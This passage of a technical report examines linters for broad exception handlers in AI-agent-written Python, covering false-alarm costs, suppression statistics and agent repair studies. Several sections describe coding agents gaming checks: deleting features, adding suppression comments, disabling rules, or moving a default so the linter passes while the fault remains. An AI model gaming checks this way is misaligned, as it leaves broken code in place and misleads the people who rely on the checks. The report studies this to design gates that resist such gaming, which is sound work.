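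Katriel's results also depend on what counts as a problem. All 203 statements matched the pattern, and 149 were wrong in her judgement. She reported the 122 that were still in the current code to the maintainers of 73 packages. Within two weeks, the maintainers of 35 packages had acknowledged the problem, 15 of them by opening a fix, and only two had defended their code. The 35 were most of the 40 packages that replied, but under half of the 73 contacted. Katriel didn't measure how many exceptions the statements had hidden when the code ran.

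"Worth changing" is the most useful standard for a check on new code. Waiting for a handler to hide a failure would defeat the purpose of the check, and many hidden failures leave no record to count. No known study has applied this standard to a large sample of agent-written broad handlers.

### The cost of judging 200 reports

Suppose a linter flags 200 broad handlers in the accounts project and a developer needs five minutes to judge each one. All the figures in this example are invented. Judging them takes 200 × 5 = 1,000 minutes, or 16 hours and 40 minutes, however many turn out to be faults. What the team gets for that time depends on precision:

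| Share that are faults | Faults found | False alarms | Time spent on false alarms | Time per fault found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 60 | 140 | 11 h 40 min | 16.7 min |
| 60% | 120 | 80 | 6 h 40 min | 8.3 min |
| 90% | 180 | 20 | 1 h 40 min | 5.6 min |

The review time per fault found is five minutes divided by the precision, or about 17 minutes at a precision of 30%. Reviewing the reports saves time overall if an average fault would otherwise take longer than that to deal with later. Tracing one wrong amount through a set of accounts could easily take more than 17 minutes, so even 30% precision looks worthwhile for this project.

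The time per useful finding also depends on the standard for counting a handler as a problem. Suppose 120 of the 200 handlers are worth changing, but only 12 have hidden a failure so far. The same two days of work then come to 8.3 minutes for each handler worth changing, or 83 minutes for each one that has hidden a failure. A supporter of the rule could quote the first figure and an opponent the second.

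False alarms can cause two other harms that the table leaves out. Developers or agents may mistakenly remove correct handlers. If they remove one in ten, they break 14 at a precision of 30% and two at 90%. Developers may also stop reading some of the reports. If 140 false alarms lead the developer to read only half of them, the team finds about 30 of the 60 faults.

### How many false alarms developers accept

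Google's developers see most static analysis results during code review, through a system called Tricorder. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, which describes the system as of January 2018, defines an "effective false positive" as a report after which the developer took no positive action. A correct report therefore counts as an effective false positive if the developer didn't understand it and so did nothing, but a mistaken report doesn't if it led the developer to make the code clearer.

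Google allows up to 10% effective false positives for checks shown in code review, but none for checks that stop the code from compiling. Reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each report. If a check's ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks rises above 10%, the Tricorder team disables it until somebody improves it. Reports received about 250 "Not useful" clicks and over 5,000 "Please fix" clicks a day. Google puts the overall rate of effective false positives at just below 5%.

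Under Google's limits, only the 90% row of the invented example comes close to being acceptable in code review, and none would justify blocking code. W0718 can't meet the blocking standard in a project with even one loop like version 7, unless someone first marks that loop as exempt. But these limits are only one company's policy, and Google's teams can choose stricter checks for their own projects. An accounting team might accept more false alarms than a team that builds a photo viewer.

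The limits came from Google's experience with FindBugs, a Java analysis tool. In 2009, hundreds of Google engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 of its warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of them but fixed only 16%. Google later showed the warnings in code review, but stopped in 2011, partly because false positives had made developers lose confidence in the tool. This supports the claim that developers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms, although the warnings covered many kinds of bug, not just error handling.

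TechBeacon reports that Facebook aimed for developers to fix 70% to 80% of the bugs its tools flagged. *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives* explains that companies use this "fix rate" because nobody knows the true number of faults in industrial code. The measure is less reliable with agents, since an agent may edit any line that a tool flags, including a correct one.

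### How often developers silence exception rules

Suppression comments may undercount false alarms. The closest published figure for exception rules comes from the PEP 760 debate, where 1,801 of the 24,633 lines with bare handlers (7.3%) also had a `noqa` comment. Many of the other lines may be in projects that don't run a linter or have turned the rule off in their settings, so 7.3% could be far below the share that developers consider correct.

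Developers also suppress warnings that aren't false positives. *Quieting the Static* (2023) found that false positives accounted for only about 5% of the suppressions it studied. Others covered test code or places where the warning was irrelevant.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, counted 7,357 suppressions in 46 Python projects that use Pylint, about one for every six files. In the ten projects they examined closely, 50.8% of the suppressions no longer affected any warning. Some had been useful until a developer fixed the code but left the suppression comment in place. A count of suppressions can therefore overstate the number of current objections to a rule, as well as understate it.

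### Making false alarms cheaper

A project can avoid many false alarms by putting its legitimate broad handlers in one place. The accounts project could move the loop from version 7 into a shared function:

```python
def run_each(items, action):
    failed = []
    for item in items:
        try:
            action(item)
        # The specification says one bad item must not stop the run.
        except Exception as err:  # noqa: BLE001
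            failed.append((item, err))
    return failed
```

Each batch job then calls `run_each` and reports the failures it returns. In the earlier example of a project with ten functions like version 2 and thirty loops like version 7, the linter flagged all forty handlers, of which ten were faults. After this change, it would flag only those ten and one handler that has a suppression comment. A reviewer still has to check that each job reports the returned failures, because a job that ignores them would hide them all.

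For projects that can't share code this way, an allowlist is simpler. Ruff can turn off BLE001 for chosen files, such as those in `jobs/`, but it would then also miss a copy of version 2 in that directory. The allowlist should apply to the whole project, not to individual developers. Google once let developers hide results for themselves, and when it removed the option, their complaints revealed linter bugs that hiding the results had concealed.

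Checking only new code also helps. In a Google survey, developers said 74% of the problems flagged during compilation were real, but only 21% of those found in checked-in code. Google's explanation is that tests and reviews had already removed the worst problems from the older code. Silent fallbacks can get past both, so that reasoning is weaker for them, and a team that starts with new code still has to review its old handlers.

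When a developer suppresses a warning, the comment should cover one line and one rule. *Quieting the Static* found that 48% of the suppressions written as annotations in the code covered a whole method. Hu and colleagues traced 1,537 suppressions through their projects' histories and found 59 that may have unintentionally hidden a total of at least 184 later warnings. In the accounts project, a suppression for a whole file could hide a version 2 that an agent adds next month. Ruff's rule RUF100 reports `noqa` comments that no longer suppress anything, so a project can remove them before they hide something new.

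The project can also require a reason beside each suppression. A reviewer should reject "Needed for robustness" because it would fit any handler. The reason in `run_each` refers to the specification, which the reviewer can look up.

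## Whether agents repair the code or only satisfy the check

When a gate blocks a commit, the agent edits the code and the linter runs again. If the linter has nothing left to report, the commit goes through, even if the fault is still there. Suppose BLE001 has reported the broad handler in version 2. The agent can get rid of that report in at least eight ways:

| Agent's response | BLE001 | W0718 | Semgrep rule | If the yen is missing |
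| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the handler | – | – | – | error |
| Re-raise with the currency's name (version 6) | – | – | – | error |
| Name two exceptions (version 4) | – | – | reported | returns 1.0 |
| Log the traceback (version 3) | – | reported | reported | logs, returns 1.0 |
| Move the default into the lookup (version 5) | – | – | – | returns 1.0 |
| Add `# noqa: BLE001` | – | reported | reported | returns 1.0 |
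| Switch off BLE001 in Ruff's settings | – | reported | reported | returns 1.0 |
| Delete the currency feature | – | – | – | nothing converts yen |

BLE001 reports nothing after any of these edits, but only two of them, removing the handler and re-raising the exception, repair the fault. Pylint's W0718 and the Semgrep rule would together catch four of the six false repairs, but none of the three tools would catch the moved default or the deleted feature. Pylint and Semgrep also have their own suppression comments, so an agent that suppresses Ruff's warning can suppress theirs too.

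No known study has counted how often agents choose each response to a reported handler. The closest experiment used other kinds of fault.

### When agents delete the feature

*Fixed or Deleted?* tested how well coding agents repair code that breaks a project's own rules, such as a ban on console output in certain files. It used 30 small pull requests to ten open-source projects in five languages. Twenty-five of them contained a total of 31 planted defects, and the other five were correct. Claude Code worked on every pull request with a small model (Haiku 4.5), a medium one (Sonnet 5.5) and a large one (Fable 5.1).

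In one workflow, the agent had to review the change on its own and fix any problems it found. In another, it received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker that had each project's rules. Each finding gave the location of the violation and the goal of the repair, but no patch. If findings remained, the agent got a second session. CodeAssure also flagged when the agent had deleted a file that the pull request added. A third workflow kept the findings but switched off this deletion check. The experiment ran each combination five times, for a total of 1,350 runs.

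A run counted as a repair only if the defect was gone, the code compiled and the new feature was still there. The table gives the results for Haiku, Sonnet and Fable in that order, including a smaller test with GitHub Copilot's code review:

| Workflow | Repaired | Runs that removed the feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent alone | 26%, 46%, 45% | 13, 31, 44 of 125 |
| Copilot's review comments | 32%, 46%, not tested | 13, 9 of 72, not tested |
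| Findings without the deletion check | 54%, 70%, 85% | 19, 29, 17 of 125 |
| Findings with the deletion check | 69%, 90%, 93% | 7, 2, 0 of 125 |

Fable, the largest model, deleted the feature most often when it worked alone. This literally follows the instruction to fix any problems that the pull request introduces, since a deleted file can't break a rule. Fable would have scored 80% instead of 45% if the score had been based only on whether the defect was gone.

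Without the deletion check, the findings reduced feature deletion only for Fable, from 44 runs to 17. Sonnet deleted the feature about as often with the findings as without them, and Haiku deleted it more often with them. With the check, agents mostly rewrote the code instead, and each change cost 13% to 42% more.

The deletion check detects only missing or empty files, so it misses features that an agent removes from inside a file. In 21 of the 202 Python repairs, the agent kept the file but deleted the behaviour that the pull request had added. One of these edits deleted a function that validated input, which also removed a forbidden import. In the accounts program, an agent could keep `rates.py` but drop support for foreign currencies.

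An incomplete report can also lead to an incomplete repair. One pull request broke four calls to the same function, but CodeAssure reported only one of them. In four of its five runs, Haiku fixed only that call, although it had repaired all four every time it worked alone. For the same reason, an agent that repairs a reported version 2 might leave an unreported version 5 in the next function.

### What the report tells the agent

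The findings helped most when the code didn't reveal the rule. When a defect was visible in the code, such as a renamed function whose callers still used the old name, the models repaired it without findings in 14 or 15 of 15 runs. They repaired violations of rules about the project's structure in 5 to 19 of 45 runs without findings, and in 35 to 45 with them.

The code also doesn't show the rule that every currency on an invoice must have a rate. BLE001 prohibits catching `Exception`, and version 4 complies. A custom check's message could instead give the goal of the repair, such as "a missing rate must reach the caller as an error".

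Copilot's comments made no detectable difference to the repair rate, but Copilot ran with default settings and no instructions about the projects' rules, and the agent had only one session to respond. Nine free analysis tools, also without project-specific rules, together detected 8 of the 31 defects. Pylint found one of the seven Python defects, and Ruff found none. CodeAssure at least partly detected all 31, but it had rules for the types of defects the author planted. The comparison is therefore better evidence for writing project rules than for buying CodeAssure.

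On the five correct pull requests, agents working alone made unnecessary edits in 61 of 75 runs and deleted the feature in another five. With Copilot's comments, they edited the code in 24 of 30 runs. CodeAssure reported nothing on these pull requests, and agents given its report left the code alone in all 75 runs. But the instructions also differed, because these agents had to fix only the listed findings, while agents working alone had to look for problems themselves. A request to "clean up the error handling" may therefore be riskier for the batch loop in version 7 than a request to fix one reported handler.

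The author works for the company that sells CodeAssure. The same team built the program that scored the repairs, but that program doesn't use the checker, and the outcome of every run is public. More importantly, the study doesn't list swallowed exceptions among its defect classes, so the 69% to 93% range can't be used to predict results for broad handlers. Agents may delete whole features less often when fixing broad handlers, because they can usually remove a handler by deleting a few lines. Smaller false repairs, such as logging the exception and still returning 1.0, seem more likely.

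### Sending linter reports back to a model

Researchers have fed Pylint reports back to models in several experiments. In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write Python code for 470 tasks and revise it for up to ten rounds. In each round, the prompt marked some of the problems that Pylint or the security checker Bandit had found. The rate of Pylint warnings fell from over 50% to 11%. The warning category includes Pylint's rules on bare and broad handlers, but the researchers summarise the category only as a whole.

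One of their examples shows how a repair can pass the tools' checks but still break the program. GPT-4o had written a function that counts the rows in an SQLite table. If the database raised an error, the function's error handler printed it and returned `None`. The tools flagged a missing description at the top of the file, the name of the handler's variable, and the way the function put the table's name into its query, which an attacker might exploit.

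GPT-4o renamed the variable, changed the query to `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?`, and passed the table name as a parameter. Blyth and colleagues count two of the three problems as resolved and criticise only the missing description. But SQLite allows placeholders for values, not table names, so it always rejects this query. The handler then prints the error, and the function returns `None` for every table. The handler was narrow, so the rules on broad handlers did not apply to it.

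The full method partly protects against this by discarding a revision that fails the task's tests if the previous version passed them. When both versions fail, it keeps the one with the less serious linter findings, so it can still select a broken program. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that 36.7% of programs passed their tests at the start and 46.59% passed after ten rounds. The feedback improved the code overall, but more than half of the programs still failed.

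Kadam reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and concluded that feedback from a tool reliably reduces the problems that tool reports. Other measures often improve less. In *Leveraging Static Analysis for Feedback-Driven Security Patching in LLM-Generated Code*, Alrashedy, Aljasser and colleagues reduced vulnerabilities by up to 33% as measured by Bandit, which supplied the feedback, but by up to 12% as measured by CodeQL. The two tools check for different weaknesses, so some gap would be likely even if every repair were genuine.

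The review also lists cases where models satisfied a tool without improving the code. Human reviewers rejected some repairs that passed CodeQL, and in another case deleted code received a perfect maintainability score.

Kadam then compared a linter feedback loop with a simpler method that used the same number of model calls, in which the model writes several versions and a program picks the one with the best linter results. The loop removed 61% to 64% of the maintainability problems that analysis tools found in code from a single attempt. But a language model acting as judge rated the loop's code lower than the simpler method's for all four models tested, by 0.17 to 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Human raters also scored the loop's code slightly lower, though that difference could be due to chance.

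For three of the four models, the loop reduced correctness on an older set of programming problems by up to 10 percentage points compared with a single attempt, even though it kept only revisions that passed the tests available to it. The loss didn't appear on contest problems published after the models' training, so it may be specific to the older problems. The loss is still a reason to keep some tests hidden from the agent.

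Linter feedback can do more harm when it conflicts with the task. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) found that when an alert contradicted the task, models tended to follow the alert and break the program. A BLE001 report on version 7 is such an alert, because the specification requires the loop to continue. Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out alerts that conflict with the specification before the model receives them.

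### Why narrowing a handler is hard

Narrowing a handler is sometimes the right repair, as it is for Willison's SQLite helper. The agent must know which exceptions the code inside the `try` block can raise. If the agent names too few, the helper will crash on an error it was meant to handle.

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested a simpler form of this skill by giving models a short Python function and one input, then asking for the result. GPT-5.2 was right for about 81% of the inputs that ran normally, but it identified the exception for only about 15% of the inputs that raised one.

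That drop is largely due to the prompt, which asked for an output and never mentioned exceptions. After the researchers added one instruction and one example about exceptions, GPT-5.2 identified about 81% of them, and Gemini 3 Pro improved from 49% to 98%. So the models could usually work out the exception, but often didn't consider one until the prompt mentioned exceptions. A team can therefore tell its agent to list the exceptions each call can raise before it edits a handler.

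Adding instructions to consider exceptions and track variable types lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on ordinary inputs from 81% to 76%, partly because the model predicted exceptions that didn't occur. An agent that makes this mistake while writing code could add handlers for failures that can't happen.

Accuracy also varied by exception type. With the original prompt, GPT-5.2 identified 83% of the `KeyError` cases, 15% of the `ValueError` cases and 5% of the `TypeError` cases. All three can occur in `get_rate`, so an agent with the same weakness could narrow the handler to the `KeyError` for a missing entry and overlook the other two.

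The functions in this test were small, and the model was given the exact input. A handler has to cover any input, and the exceptions often come from libraries or functions in other files. *CATCHALL* (Tao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied this harder problem in Java code from Android apps. GPT-4o had to name the exception type the original developer had caught. It was right in 39% of cases when it had only the code around the handler.

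CatchAll, the tool they built, raised this to 54% by giving the model three kinds of information:

- a map from function calls to the exceptions that developers have caught around them in other projects
- the chain of calls leading to and from the code
- patterns from similar handlers

The researchers also inserted 100 generated handlers into real projects and ran tests that triggered the exceptions. With CatchAll, 29% of the handlers passed, compared with 13% for GPT-4o alone. Only 9% passed when CatchAll ran without its map of which calls raise which exceptions, so that information seems to matter most. GPT-4o is an old model now, and current ones may need less help.

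CatchAll is less useful for deciding what the handler should do. It treats the developers' own handlers as correct, and the sample pattern in its instructions logs the exception and then assigns a default value, as version 3 does. A project could use such a map to find the right exception types without copying the patterns.

Knowing every exception `get_rate` can raise wouldn't repair version 2, though, because an agent could name all five and still return 1.0 for each.

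### When the agent suppresses the warning

For version 7, a suppression comment is a reasonable response, and an agent forbidden to add one could break the batch job. The agent therefore has to decide which reports deserve a repair. *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) describes an agent that makes this decision when handling warnings from the code checker SonarQube in Java projects.

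For each warning, CodeCureAgent considers whether the rule applies, whether the developer may have broken it on purpose, and whether a repair would break anything. It then repairs the code or adds a suppression comment. A separate program accepts the edit if the project builds, the warning is gone, no new warnings have appeared, and the tests pass.

The researchers ran it on 1,000 warnings with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. The agent treated 696 as real problems and suppressed the other 304 as false positives. The program accepted 303 of the 304 suppressions, but this is a weak check because a suppression comment removes the warning without changing the code's behaviour, whether or not the warning was right.

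One of the researchers then judged 291 decisions by hand. The agent was right in 186 of the 191 cases where it decided to repair the code, but in only 81 of the 100 where it decided to suppress the warning. The other 19 suppressions hid problems that should have been repaired. If an agent suppressed 60 of the 200 reports in the accounts project and made mistakes at the same rate, about 11 of those suppressions would hide real faults. The rate for exception rules could be quite different, since the hand-checked sample contained one warning for each of 291 rules.

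CodeCureAgent had to guess the developer's intention from the code and the rule's documentation. An agent that has the original request can do better, at least when the request mentions what should happen after a failure.

There seems to be no published count of how often ordinary coding agents add suppression comments to their commits. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) removed existing markers such as `noqa` from projects and found almost no change in how much text the agents processed, but that doesn't show how often agents write new ones. Researchers could get a count from Liu and colleagues' collection of AI-written commits by comparing the suppression comments before and after each commit, then checking a sample by hand to separate those on handlers like version 7 from those on handlers like version 2.

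### Checking the repair

The agent shouldn't be able to change the rules it has to satisfy. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, the projects' rule files were read-only for the agent. In the accounts project, an agent that can edit `pyproject.toml` can remove BLE001 from the list or exclude `rates.py` from the check. A team can prevent this by having the server use the main branch's settings and requiring a person to approve any change to them.

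The gate also needs to count suppressed reports. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) describes a security scanner from Cisco that runs Semgrep and obeys its suppression comments. A dangerous line with such a comment disappears from the scanner's results, which don't even give the number of suppressed findings. Semgrep has an option to ignore the comments, and so does Ruff:

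```
ruff check --select BLE001 .
ruff check --select BLE001 --ignore-noqa .
```

If the first command reports nothing and the second reports three handlers, the project has three suppressed handlers. The gate can also run the second command on the main branch and ask for a person's approval when the agent's change increases the number. RUF100 flags only unused `noqa` comments, so it doesn't catch a new `noqa` on version 2, which is in use.

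A script can also reject a suppression with no reason beside it, but a person has to check whether the reason is true. For example, an agent could write "the specification says to continue" beside version 2.

To detect deleted features, the gate can start by listing the files that a change removes:

```
git diff --diff-filter=D --name-only main
```

This command misses an emptied file or a deleted function. A short script could find those by comparing the function names in the two syntax trees, though it would also report functions the agent renamed for good reasons. An ordinary test that the euro's rate is 1.08 would fail if `get_rate` disappeared, as long as the agent can't delete the test.

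An agent can still pass all of these checks by moving the default into the lookup, which changes no settings, adds no comments and deletes no functions. The gate should therefore also run the missing-currency test after every repair. That test fails on this edit because the function still returns 1.0 for the yen.
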